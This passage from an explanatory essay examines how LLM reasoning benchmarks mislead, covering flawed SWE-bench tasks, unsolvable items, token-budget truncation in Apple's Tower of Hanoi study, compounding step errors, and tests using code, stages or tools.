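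That was not enough. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which covered 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details of the code that a correct repair did not need. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a working repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for requirements that the description left out. For example, one set of tests covered three bugs when the description mentioned only one.

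The 59.4% figure covers only problems that o3 often failed, which are more likely to be broken than the rest. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share of broken problems could be higher, because the auditors did not check the problems that o3 solved reliably.

Impossible items can also reveal inflated scores. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a particular version of the software. When a model passes an item that nobody could reasonably pass from the description, it has probably seen the answer, or something close to it, in training.

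OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of all 731. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task independently and found 249 to be broken, or 34.1%.

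Not all of these flaws lowered scores. In 9.4% of all tasks, the problem the engineers named most often was overly lenient tests, which let incomplete repairs pass. The best pass rate had also reached 80.3%, which would have been impossible if none of the broken tasks could be passed. Subtracting the broken share from 100% therefore does not give the highest possible score, because a broken task may be impossible, passable by a lucky guess, or too easy.

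### Questions that no model could answer

When every model in a group fails a question, the question may be very hard or the test may be flawed. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, tried to measure how often the test is the cause. They gave 51,689 questions from six benchmarks to four models from Google's Gemma 4 family and used another copy of one of those models to grade the answers. For 17.0% of the questions, no model received full marks.

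Garg and Sagtani attribute much of this to three causes:

- The judge rewarded style as well as correctness. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, it gave full marks to 58.3% of the largest model's answers, although the model chose the right letter in 82.1% of the answers that a program could read. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the judge was too generous, giving full marks to 88.8% when 83.3% were correct.
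- Many answers ran into the output budget, which was only 256 tokens for MMLU and 512 for MedQA. This cut off 65% and 57% of the responses.
- The program that looked for the chosen letter found none in 5.4% to 12.4% of the MMLU responses, depending on the model. Many of these were truncated as well, so the causes overlap.

These errors are large, but they don't show how many of the 17.0% were solvable. Nearly three-quarters of the unsolved items came from ShareGPT and Alpaca, two collections of conversations and open-ended instructions. These have no answer key, so the judge's opinion was the only standard for grading them.

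The corrected figures for the other benchmarks are probably too high. Garg and Sagtani put the unsolvable share of MMLU at about 17.9% when answers are graded with the answer key, compared with 20.5% when the judge grades them. For MedQA, the shares are 16.7% with the key and 3.0% with the judge. But both corrected figures are the error rate of the largest model alone. A question counts as unsolved only if all four models miss it, and the smaller models probably got some of the largest model's missed questions right.

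A better sign that many of these questions were answerable is that DeepSeek-Chat, a model outside the group, solved 46.7% of the MMLU questions and 36.2% of the MedQA questions it received from the unsolved set. We can't tell from this whether bad grading or a difference in ability explains the gap, but it does show that other models may be able to solve questions that every model in the group failed.

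Fixing a benchmark's flawed questions can expose real model mistakes that were easy to blame on the flaws. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Joshua Vendrow and colleagues revised questions from 15 popular benchmarks to remove wrong answer keys and ambiguous wording, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. Leading models still made mistakes on them, even in elementary-school word problems.

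An audit should include a sample of the answers the grader accepted as well as those it rejected. If researchers review only the rejected answers, every correction will raise the score.

### Using impossible puzzles on purpose

Researchers can also include impossible puzzles deliberately, to test whether a model notices that a problem has no solution.

The prompt has to allow the answer that a puzzle is impossible. In Apple's version, the question is how the group should cross the river, which implies that it can. It would be fairer to tell the model that some puzzles have no solution and how to report that. The test should also mix impossible puzzles with solvable ones that look almost the same, such as six pairs (impossible) and five pairs (solvable) with a three-seat boat, or four and three pairs with a two-seat boat. Otherwise a model could get a high score by calling every puzzle impossible.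 It helps to report separately how often the model solves the solvable puzzles, how often it wrongly calls them impossible, and how often it recognizes the impossible ones.

Even then, a model may answer "no solution" correctly from memory. Efimova notes that the mathematician Luca Pacioli knew in the early sixteenth century that four or five couples need a boat with three seats. One remedy is to use less familiar variants. Spahn and Zeilberger allow unequal numbers of missionaries and cannibals, and require the missionaries to outnumber the cannibals by a chosen margin. Their program can determine whether any small version has a solution.

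Another remedy is to ask for a proof that a program can check. For four pairs and two seats, only 11 positions are reachable if the solver ignores names, so a model can list them all in a short answer. The grader then checks that the list includes the starting position but not the goal, and that every legal crossing from a listed position leads to a listed position. A list that passes these checks proves that the puzzle is impossible, and a model cannot pass them just by guessing "no solution".

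## Scaling difficulty within the output budget

A solvable puzzle can still be an unfair test if the model has no room to write out the solution. Larger puzzles usually have longer answers, so a score that falls as a puzzle grows has at least three possible causes. The answer may no longer fit into the output budget, the extra moves may give the model more chances to make a mistake, or the larger puzzle may need reasoning that the model can't do. Simple arithmetic can show whether the answer fits, and a short formula makes it possible to test whether the extra chances for mistakes explain the drop.

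### How many tokens an answer needs

In Apple's notation, a Tower of Hanoi move is three numbers in brackets, for the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. Opus and Lawsen checked this format with OpenAI's tokenizer and estimated about 10 tokens per move. A list of 2^N − 1 moves therefore needs about 10 × (2^N − 1) tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Tokens for two lists |
|---|---|---|---|
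| 5 | 31 | 310 | 620 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 20,460 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 81,900 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 163,820 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 655,340 |

With a budget of 64,000 tokens, no model could have passed at 13 disks or more, however well it reasoned. The zero scores at those sizes were artifacts of the test, and Apple's researchers later dropped all sizes above 12. But the list of moves for eight disks, where the collapse began, takes up only 4% of the budget. Other companies' models split text into tokens differently, but that hardly matters here, because each move would have to take about 250 tokens for the eight-disk list to exceed the budget.

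The largest size in the revised paper, twelve disks, may still be unfair. The prompt told models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning, and then to give it again as the final answer. A model that followed these instructions would write the list at least twice, which takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the output budget allows. The budget has room for six copies of the list with ten disks and 25 copies with eight.

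The ordinary models also collapsed, even though they write no separate reasoning and so had nearly the whole budget for the list. Shojaee and colleagues note that on the largest puzzles these models sometimes got further before their first error than the reasoning versions. In the other three puzzles, the answers at the point of collapse are even shorter. Checker Jumping with four checkers of each color takes 24 moves, or a few hundred tokens.

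### Recording how each response ended

This arithmetic gives only the minimum. A model can also use up its budget on reasoning before it gets to the answer, and the only way to find out is to record how each response ended. The software that runs a model normally reports whether the model stopped by itself or hit the limit. For a puzzle, a useful record distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- **Cut off:** the response hit the limit before the list was complete. The next step is to raise the budget.
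- **Stopped early:** the model ended the response itself, with an incomplete list or just a description of the method. The next step is to make clear that it should write out every move.
- **Unreadable:** the response ended normally, but the grading program found no list in it. The next step is to read the response and perhaps fix the program.
- **Complete but wrong:** the list breaks a rule or misses the goal. Only this ending is direct evidence of an error in planning or in carrying out the plan.

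Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, kept a similar record for 2,550 responses from three of Alibaba's Qwen models and two DeepSeek models. The questions came from MATH, a set of competition problems, and ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, 49 of 450 Qwen responses to the mathematics problems hit the limit without giving a final answer, compared with 5 of 300 DeepSeek responses. None of the responses to the science questions did so.

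The same budget can therefore limit one model more than another, and in a table of accuracies this would look like a difference in ability. When Yang and Hou gave the DeepSeek models 8,192 tokens, all five responses that had been unfinished reached an answer, three correct and two wrong. Yang and Hou had switched off the models' written reasoning, so truncation at these budgets would probably have been more common with it on.

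It also helps to record, before grading, whether each response finished. With an automatic grader, the DeepSeek models scored 7.89 percentage points below the Qwen models in mathematics. After three AI judges rechecked suspected grading mistakes, the DeepSeek models were 6.89 points ahead. The judges reviewed a much larger share of DeepSeek's rejected answers, so the reversal is weak evidence about which models are better. The counts of unfinished responses stayed the same because they don't depend on the judges.

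A response can fail in more than one way. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B made its first illegal move at move 23 of a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi. It kept making invalid moves and declared the puzzle solved at move 63, although the shortest solution takes 127 moves. If the position of the first error weren't recorded, the model would seem only to have stopped too soon.

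Shojaee and colleagues recorded first errors and token counts, but their filter for correctly formatted responses may have removed some that stopped early or were unreadable. The number of responses behind each score also seems to have varied. The paper reports 18.2% accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 on eight disks, which is impossible with 25 responses because each would count for 4%. A table showing how responses ended at each puzzle size would have answered much of the later criticism.

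### Raising the budget until the score stops changing

If many responses hit the output limit, the obvious next step is to rerun the same items with a higher one. Verma (2026) did this in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, testing Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With a 256-token limit, the model got 52% right and 59% of its responses hit the limit. These figures were 92% and 3% with 512 tokens, and 93% and 0.2% with 1,024.

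Raising the limit further made almost no difference. In a second run, going from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed only seven of the 1,319 answers and left accuracy at about 93%. The average response grew only from 290 to 293 tokens, because most responses had ended long before the limit. A generous output budget may therefore add few tokens to the total.

Reasoning models need a much larger output budget. When Verma switched on the model's written reasoning and allowed 256 tokens, every response hit the limit before giving an answer, and accuracy was 8.4%. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect at a higher limit. Cutting Qwen3-4B's budget from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 lowered its average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93.3% of its responses hit the new limit.

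An output budget that is large enough for one test may be too small for another. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), fewer than 1% of responses to the MATH-500 problems hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, but the reasoning models hit it in 7% to 11% of cases on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Even 128,000 tokens can be too few. In *GVS5H* (2026), raising the limit from 128,000 to 250,000 tokens added 3.2 percentage points to Qwen3.8-27B's coding score, while GPT-5.6-Terra never hit the lower limit in 500 attempts.

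Leaving out unfinished responses makes a model look better than it is. Harder problems tend to need longer answers, so this removes hard problems more often than easy ones. Estimating what the model would have scored with more room is also unreliable, because models differ in how much a token limit hurts them. *Broken Chains* (2026) tested models on competition mathematics with only 10% of the tokens they needed. Grok still got 83% right, while the OpenAI and DeepSeek models got nothing right. Gemini scored 67% without written reasoning and 17% with reasoning that broke off partway.

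Verma advises raising the budget until almost no responses hit the limit and the score is within a chosen margin of its plateau, then confirming the setting on other questions. For Apple's puzzles, testers have to do this separately at each size, because a budget big enough for seven disks may not be enough for ten. If a model scored close to zero on eight disks with budgets of 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, and few responses hit the limit, the budget would not be the cause.

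### How small errors add up

Even when the answer fits easily within the output budget, a long list of steps is harder to get completely right than a short one. Step accuracy, p, is the probability that a model gets a single step right. If p is the same for every step, the steps are independent, and one uncorrected error makes the answer wrong, then the chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting T steps right is p^T.

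*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's per-step accuracy p to calculate its horizon length, the number of steps H it can complete without error at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a success rate of 50%, the horizon length is about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and about 693 steps when p is 0.999. The two models would look almost the same in a test of single steps, with scores of 99% and 99.9%, but the second could complete tasks ten times as long. In Tower of Hanoi, their chances of a perfect list would be:

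| Disks | Moves | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so it squares the chance of success and then multiplies it by p. If p, the accuracy on each move, is 0.99, the chance of success falls from 73% with five disks to 53% with six, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. The model is just as reliable on each move with nine disks as with five, but a chart of success against the number of disks looks like a collapse. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) points out that an error rate of one in 1,000 would be great on an ordinary benchmark but makes failure inevitable on a task with thousands of steps.

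Researchers had already seen this effect in the opposite direction around 2022, when several groups reported that language models suddenly gained some abilities once they reached a certain size. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model has to get every digit of a sum right, its score can stay near zero while its accuracy on each digit steadily improves. With partial credit for the same kind of arithmetic, the sudden gains became gradual.

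### Testing the formula on Apple's data

Apple's study used the same all-or-nothing grading, so a small, steady error rate could in principle have produced its collapse in accuracy. The paper also reports where the first error usually came, so readers can check this explanation.

If a model gets each move right with the same probability p, its first error comes on average at move 1/(1 − p). In the paper's reply to critics, the first error with eight disks comes at around move 40, which suggests that p is 0.975. With that accuracy, a model would get all 31 moves for five disks right only 0.975^31, or 46%, of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks.

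The paper's later section on failures gives a different figure for eight disks, putting the first error at around move 50 instead of 40. The paper also doesn't specify whether the typical position is an average or a median, and it describes the models in general, whereas the five-disk result is for Claude. None of this makes the formula fit the five-disk result. Whether the figure is 40 or 50, and an average or a median, the formula predicts a success rate between 46% and 65% for five disks. Even at 65%, the chance of a model getting at least 24 out of 25 right is only about one in 3,000.

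Predicting eight-disk accuracy from five-disk accuracy leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that "nearly perfect" with five disks means 24 correct responses out of 25, or 96%. A list for eight disks is 8.2 times as long, so the formula predicts a success rate of 0.96^8.2, or about 71%. Actual accuracy was close to zero. On these figures, the error rate per move was roughly 10 to 20 times higher with eight disks than with five.

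A constant error rate also doesn't explain why the first error came sooner with twelve disks than with ten. That difference may be partly chance, since the positions are rough and come from a small number of responses, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between five and eight disks.

If the errors were concentrated in a few bad responses, the extra errors in those responses didn't lower the score, because a list of moves fails at its first illegal move. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), which applies the formula to all four of Apple's puzzles, is therefore wrong to treat the formula's predictions as an upper bound on the grounds that one error can make the next more likely.

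If anything, clustering of errors raises the number of perfect lists. Suppose a fifth of responses have a 10% chance of an error on each move and the rest have no errors. The average error rate is then 2%, for which the formula predicts 53% success with five disks, but at least 80% of the lists would be perfect. The same mixture would also produce at least 80% perfect lists with eight disks, but the models Apple tested produced hardly any.

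The models became less reliable on each move as the puzzle grew, since neither the output budget nor a constant error rate per move explains the collapse at eight disks.

### Errors that grow with length

A model's error rate can rise without a breakdown in reasoning. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose that the rise comes from attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to pick out the relevant earlier tokens. In a long, repetitive text, the model gives a little weight to many irrelevant tokens, and the resulting errors add up. The model chooses a wrong token only when the total error crosses a threshold.

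Their formula has two adjustable numbers, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to:

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

Here c is the length of the task. Accuracy stays close to 100% for short tasks and then drops quickly. For example, if r is set so that a model gets 99% of 31-move lists right, its accuracy falls to 24% at 127 moves and 7% at 255. With a constant error rate and the same starting point, accuracy would still be 96% at 127 moves and 92% at 255. These numbers are illustrative, not fitted to Apple's results, but they show that a model could go from near-perfect to near-zero accuracy between five and eight disks without changing how it approaches the puzzle.

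Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts and three models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It fitted most of the results well, including those for a Tower of Hanoi task in which the prompt supplied the method. Assuming a constant error rate gave a poor fit. The formula failed completely on Gemini 2.5 Pro's results for ordinary addition, possibly because that model used different methods for numbers of different lengths.

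A good fit is only moderate evidence for the proposed cause, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can take many shapes. Raju and Netrapalli also found that a version in which the noise grows more slowly with length fits about as well. A formula based only on length can't explain why models would get further with ten disks than with eight or twelve, unless the amount of noise also depends on the puzzle, and Raju and Netrapalli do allow the noise to vary with the prompt.

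The error rate can also differ from one move to the next. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that o4-mini rarely made errors anywhere in Tower of Hanoi, but got a few particular moves in long Checker Jumping puzzles wrong more than half the time. One such move is enough to keep the overall score below 50%, even if every other move is perfect. An average step accuracy would hide this, so it helps to plot errors by position before using p^T.

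### Why the models wrote less on larger puzzles

If the shorter reasoning near the collapse reflects a built-in limit, as Shojaee and colleagues believe, the models stopped reasoning too soon on puzzles that more reasoning might have helped them solve.

Opus and Lawsen suggest that the models could have continued but cut their answers short to limit the length. They quote a response from an X user who repeated the experiment, in which a model broke off its list "to avoid making this too long". They also suggest that models may underestimate how much room they have and so stop too soon. Both ideas are plausible, but Opus and Lawsen inferred them from quoted responses and didn't measure how often either happened.

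Records of how each list ended could help separate these explanations. A model that can apply the method but cuts the list short should produce only legal moves until it stops, whereas a model that has lost track of the disks should make an illegal move before stopping. Apple's simulator stored the type of each failure as well as its position, so a breakdown by type would be more informative than the position alone. Depending on how the simulator treats a missing move, a list that ends after 40 legal moves and a list whose 41st move is illegal could both appear as failures around move 40.

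Researchers could test the other explanations directly:

- To test for a poor sense of the budget, they could keep the real budget fixed and change only what the prompt says about it. If the model writes more when it reads that it has 64,000 tokens than when it reads that it has 16,000, its estimate of the available room matters.
- To test for reluctance to write long answers, they could ask for 255 lines of about the same length in a pattern that needs no planning. A model that finishes this list but cuts the Tower of Hanoi list short isn't just avoiding length.
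- To test whether more reasoning would have helped, they could instruct the model to keep checking its work and see whether longer reasoning leads to more correct lists.

The average length can also mislead. If more and more responses break off after a few hundred tokens, the average can fall even while the remaining responses get longer. Shojaee and colleagues also plot the individual responses, so readers can check for such a split.

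Longer reasoning on harder problems seems to be common. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) cites a finding from seven reasoning tasks that models tend to reason longer on problems that take people longer. But the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often write far too much about simple problems and reason too little about complex ones. Both patterns could hold if reasoning gets longer as problems get harder, then gets shorter once they are beyond the model's ability. The drop in Apple's study may therefore be part of a wider pattern, but nobody has shown which of the proposed causes is responsible.

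### Why the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty

Accuracy fell as solutions got longer within a single puzzle, but the number of moves predicted accuracy poorly across different puzzles, as the early failures on River Crossing show.

Opus and Lawsen propose considering the branching factor (the number of choices at each step) as well as the number of moves. They give it as 1 for Tower of Hanoi and say that for Blocks World it grows with the square of the number of blocks. Neither figure describes the puzzles as Apple set them. Tower of Hanoi has one choice per move only for a solver who already knows the method, since the rules allow two or three moves in every position. Apple's Blocks World has only three places for stacks, so there are never more than six legal moves, however many blocks there are.

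| Puzzle near the point of collapse | Shortest solution | Legal moves to choose from | Can the solver undo a wrong move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 moves | 2 or 3 | Yes |
| Checker Jumping, 4 of each color | 24 moves | At most 2 | No |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 11 crossings | 9 at the start | Yes |
| Blocks World, 30 blocks | At least 45 moves | At most 6 | Yes |

The branching factor explains the results little better than the number of moves. Checker Jumping has the fewest choices, yet models failed it when the solution needed only 24 moves. A likely reason is that its checkers can never move back, so a legal move can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver can always reverse a bad move, and Apple's grader accepted longer solutions, so a detour didn't count as a failure. River Crossing has short solutions and reversible moves, but each crossing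 requires checking who is with whom in the boat and on both banks.

Difficulty also depends on how familiar the model is with the puzzle, which can't be measured from the puzzle's rules. A well-known puzzle with a long solution may be easier than a rare one with a short solution. Studies that increase difficulty should therefore compare sizes within one puzzle and separately report the tokens needed, the number of moves, the choices per move and the presence of dead ends. Researchers can find out which of these makes a model fail by changing one and keeping the others fixed. For instance, Raju and Netrapalli always used ten disks and asked for only the first c moves, which changes the length of the answer but not the size of the puzzle.

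## Changing the form of the answer: code, short stages and tools

The models in Apple's study had ample room to list the 255 moves for eight disks. A critic can still object that the test shouldn't ask for a long list of moves, and that the same models would succeed if they could answer in another form. Researchers have tried three kinds of change, each of which leaves the model with different work to do, though people often treat them as the same.

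| Change | Example for Tower of Hanoi | What the model still has to do | What success would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| New notation | Call the pegs A, B and C instead of 0, 1 and 2 | Everything | The old notation caused the failure |
| Short stages | Ask for a few moves at a time | Everything, but in short answers | The length of a single answer caused the failure |
| Work handed to a computer | Ask for a program, or let the model run code | Choose a method and describe it exactly | The model can state a method that works |

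### The same work in a new notation

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested people and three of OpenAI's GPT models on digit matrices, which are grids of digits with one entry missing. Replacing the digits with other symbols didn't change either group's accuracy much. Moving the missing entry away from its usual place in the bottom-right corner sharply reduced the models' accuracy, but not people's. One possible reason is that a model can fill in the last entry by continuing the text, which doesn't work for a gap in the middle.

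Code can also be just a new notation. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, gave Apple's puzzles to DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and the ordinary and reasoning versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3, with five attempts at each size. In one condition, the model turned the puzzle into Python-like code and then worked through that code itself. In another, a computer ran the model's program. DeepSeek-R1 solved Tower of Hanoi this often:

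| Condition | 5 disks | 7 disks | 9 disks | 13 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model lists the moves | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Model works through its own code | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Model answers in up to five stages, with notes | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Computer runs the model's program | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The results for nine disks are the most informative because the list of 511 moves takes about 5,100 tokens, which fits into the output budget of all four models, whereas a single list for 13 disks fits into none of them. With nine disks, all four models failed every time in the first three conditions and succeeded every time when a computer ran the program. Writing the puzzle as code helped only when the model no longer had to carry out the moves.

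### Asking for a program

Opus and Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 to solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks by writing "a Lua function that prints the solution when called" (Lua is a simple programming language). Opus and Lawsen report "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, whereas listing every move would take about 328,000.

They give no success rates or numbers of attempts, and they say in a footnote that their budget did not allow enough trials for reliable statistics. They also say these are the same models Apple tested, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears in both studies.

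The program takes only about ten lines because the method for any stack reuses the method for the next smaller one. The number of disks appears only once, so a program for 15 disks is no harder to write than one for three, and the test no longer gets harder as the puzzle grows.

Song and colleagues' results for Blocks World show the same effect. When a computer ran the programs the models wrote, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded once in five attempts at every size from three to 13 blocks. The ordinary Qwen 3 succeeded twice at every size, and both reasoning models succeeded all five times. These scores measure how often a model writes a correct program, and they don't change with the size of the puzzle.

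The Lua test shows that a model can state a well-known algorithm. Tower of Hanoi is a common beginner programming exercise, so the models had probably seen many solutions in training. The test doesn't show that they could have found the method themselves, or that they could carry it out. But it does count against the idea that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed because it didn't know how to solve the puzzle.

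To test whether a model can find a method, researchers need a puzzle that the textbook program doesn't solve. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, they could start with the disks scattered over all three pegs in a random legal arrangement. The goal is still reachable, but a program written for a single starting stack will fail.

Checker Jumping may also be less familiar to models. Song and colleagues report no successes on it in 480 attempts, including 120 in which a computer ran the program. No model solved even the smallest puzzle they used, although it takes only 15 moves and a short search program could solve it. They conclude that models still cannot solve some hard reasoning tasks, even with tools.

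If the grading was correct, the models could not turn the rules into a working program, and the length of the answer was not the cause. But a faulty grader would also produce only zeros. There is some reason to suspect the grader, because the same study reports that DeepSeek-R1 solved River Crossing puzzles with seven or more pairs, which have no solution at the boat sizes the study describes. Running a known Checker Jumping solution through the grader would help show whether it works.

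### Should a reasoning test allow tools?

In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues explain that they did not allow tools because they want to know whether a model can understand a problem, explore possible solutions and carry out logical steps. They say a correct answer from a standard program would not show this. They compare the critics to a student who complains about integrating by hand when software can do it instantly. The teacher already has the answer and wants to know whether the student understands the method.

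They also cite the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. They doubt that a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could write complex code, but they see value in tools when no ready-made program exists and the model has to develop one.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, counter that Apple forced the models to write out thousands of moves themselves, work that a good problem-solver would leave to a machine. Their evidence comes from a few ChatGPT conversations about River Crossing. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed on puzzles such as five pairs and a three-seat boat, and sometimes answered that a solvable puzzle was "logically impossible".

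With Python, both o4-mini and the ordinary model GPT-4o solved puzzles with up to five pairs, usually by writing an exhaustive search. With 20 pairs and a four-seat boat, GPT-4o used a faulty plan and didn't notice the error, while o4-mini simulated its first plan, found that it failed, and switched to one that worked.

The Tower of Hanoi results go against Apple's doubt about code. Models that could not list 511 moves wrote a correct program every time, probably because a short program leaves few chances for a mistake. The comparison with the student is stronger, but it depends on what the exam is meant to test. Integrating by hand tests whether a student knows the rules of integration, while listing 1,023 disk moves mostly tests whether a model can follow a rule it already knows without making a mistake.

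Khan and colleagues go too far when they say that the collapse is not a boundary of machine reasoning. River Crossing with five pairs takes only 11 crossings, so a tool saves the model very little copying. The hard part is finding the right order of crossings, and a search program does all of that work. Success with the program shows that the model can translate the rules into code and choose a suitable search, but not that it can find the order itself.

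They also agree with GPT-4o that an exhaustive search is infeasible with 20 pairs, but it is feasible if the solver counts people instead of naming them, as Efimova does. Each bank then has 0 to 20 actors and 0 to 20 agents, so there are at most 21 × 21 × 2 = 882 positions, where the 2 is for the bank the boat is on.

However, they sensibly suggest testing each model twice, once without tools and once with a code interpreter and a place to keep notes. Reporting both scores lets readers see how much of a failure disappears when a computer does part of the work.

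### Splitting the answer into short stages

Splitting a puzzle into short stages removes the need for one long answer but leaves all the work to the model. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried this on Tower of Hanoi with three to ten disks, running Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times at each size. In each prompt, they gave the model the current position of the disks and asked for a fixed number of further moves, and the next prompt continued from there. The model succeeded less often as the number of disks increased, and it failed consistently from about eight disks.

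This is close to the size at which models collapsed in Apple's tests, but Gemini never had to write a long list. That is fairly good evidence against Opus and Lawsen's suggestion that models fail at this size because they cut long answers short. It may also help explain why reasoning gets shorter on large puzzles. Gemini used fewer tokens per request on average once the puzzles were too hard for it, and reluctance to write a long answer doesn't easily explain the drop, because each request asked for only a few moves.

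Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the puzzle's structural complexity must cause the difficulty. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because splitting the puzzle into stages shortens each answer but not the full solution. Eight disks still take 255 moves, so small errors add up in the same way whether the model writes one list or 51 lists of five moves.

The stages also add a demand, because each new prompt requires the model to work out from the position alone which part of the plan comes next. In a single list, it can continue a pattern it has already started. A cleaner test would put the disks back into a correct position before each stage and score each stage separately. Researchers could then see whether the same number of moves becomes harder as the puzzle grows, without earlier errors affecting the result.

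The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns. The copies shared a memory, and each worked out the current position from its partner's latest moves. The pair did worse than the single model and began to struggle with only four disks, which take 15 moves. In most runs, they made no illegal moves but kept moving disks back and forth without reaching the goal.

This failure differs from the illegal moves in Apple's study, and it looks more like a lack of a plan than a slip in following one. But each copy had the extra work of reconstructing the position and continuing a plan its partner had started. The poor result is therefore better evidence about this way of cooperating than about the ability of a single model.

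The pair also kept using many tokens on puzzles it could not solve. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models judged these puzzles to be solvable. A simpler explanation is that an endless loop uses many tokens whether or not the models judge a puzzle to be solvable.

Stages may help more with other puzzles. When Song and colleagues let DeepSeek-R1 answer in up to five stages and keep notes between them, it solved Blocks World in three of five attempts with seven blocks, and in four of five with both nine and 11 blocks. When it had to give the whole answer at once, it failed every time at these sizes. However, the staged prompts also contained three worked examples that the ordinary prompt lacked, so the examples may explain some or all of the improvement.

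### Handing the calculation to a computer

Tower of Hanoi is a poor puzzle for testing what tools add, because models already know the program that solves it. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) introduces a task with a new random formula each time and an answer that is equally short at every problem size.

The formula uses only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0, so a sum is 1 when an odd number of its terms are 1. Each term is a switch multiplied by three of 12 variables, so it equals 1 only if the switch and all three variables are 1.

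The model receives the first terms of the formula and 32 examples. Each example gives the values of the switches and variables, along with the formula's result. In every example, the switch for the next term, which is hidden, is on and all later switches are off. The model has to name the three variables in the hidden term. There are 220 possible sets of three, so a random guess is right about 0.45% of the time.

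A model can find the answer like this:

1. In each example, add up the known terms whose switches are on.
2. Compare this sum with the formula's result. If they differ, the hidden term is 1, and if they agree, it is 0.
3. Keep only the examples in which the hidden term is 1. All of its variables must be 1 in these examples.
4. Cross out every variable that is 0 in any of them. With enough examples, only the variables of the hidden term remain.

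A smaller version has five variables, v1 to v5, and two variables per term. The first known term contains v1 and v2, and the second contains v3 and v5.

| Example | Switches of the known terms | v1 to v5 | Result | Sum of known terms | Hidden term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 1 0 1 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0, 1 | 1 1 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1, 1 | 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

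The hidden term is 1 in examples A, B and C. A rules out v3, B rules out v1 and C rules out v5, so the hidden term contains v2 and v4.

Koplow and colleagues call the number of known terms the depth. At a depth of 127, about half the terms are on in each example, so a solver has to evaluate about 2,000 terms across the 32 examples. At a depth of 255, the solver has to evaluate about 4,000. One mistake reverses the outcome for that example, and a solver that mistakes a hidden 0 for a 1 crosses out a correct variable.

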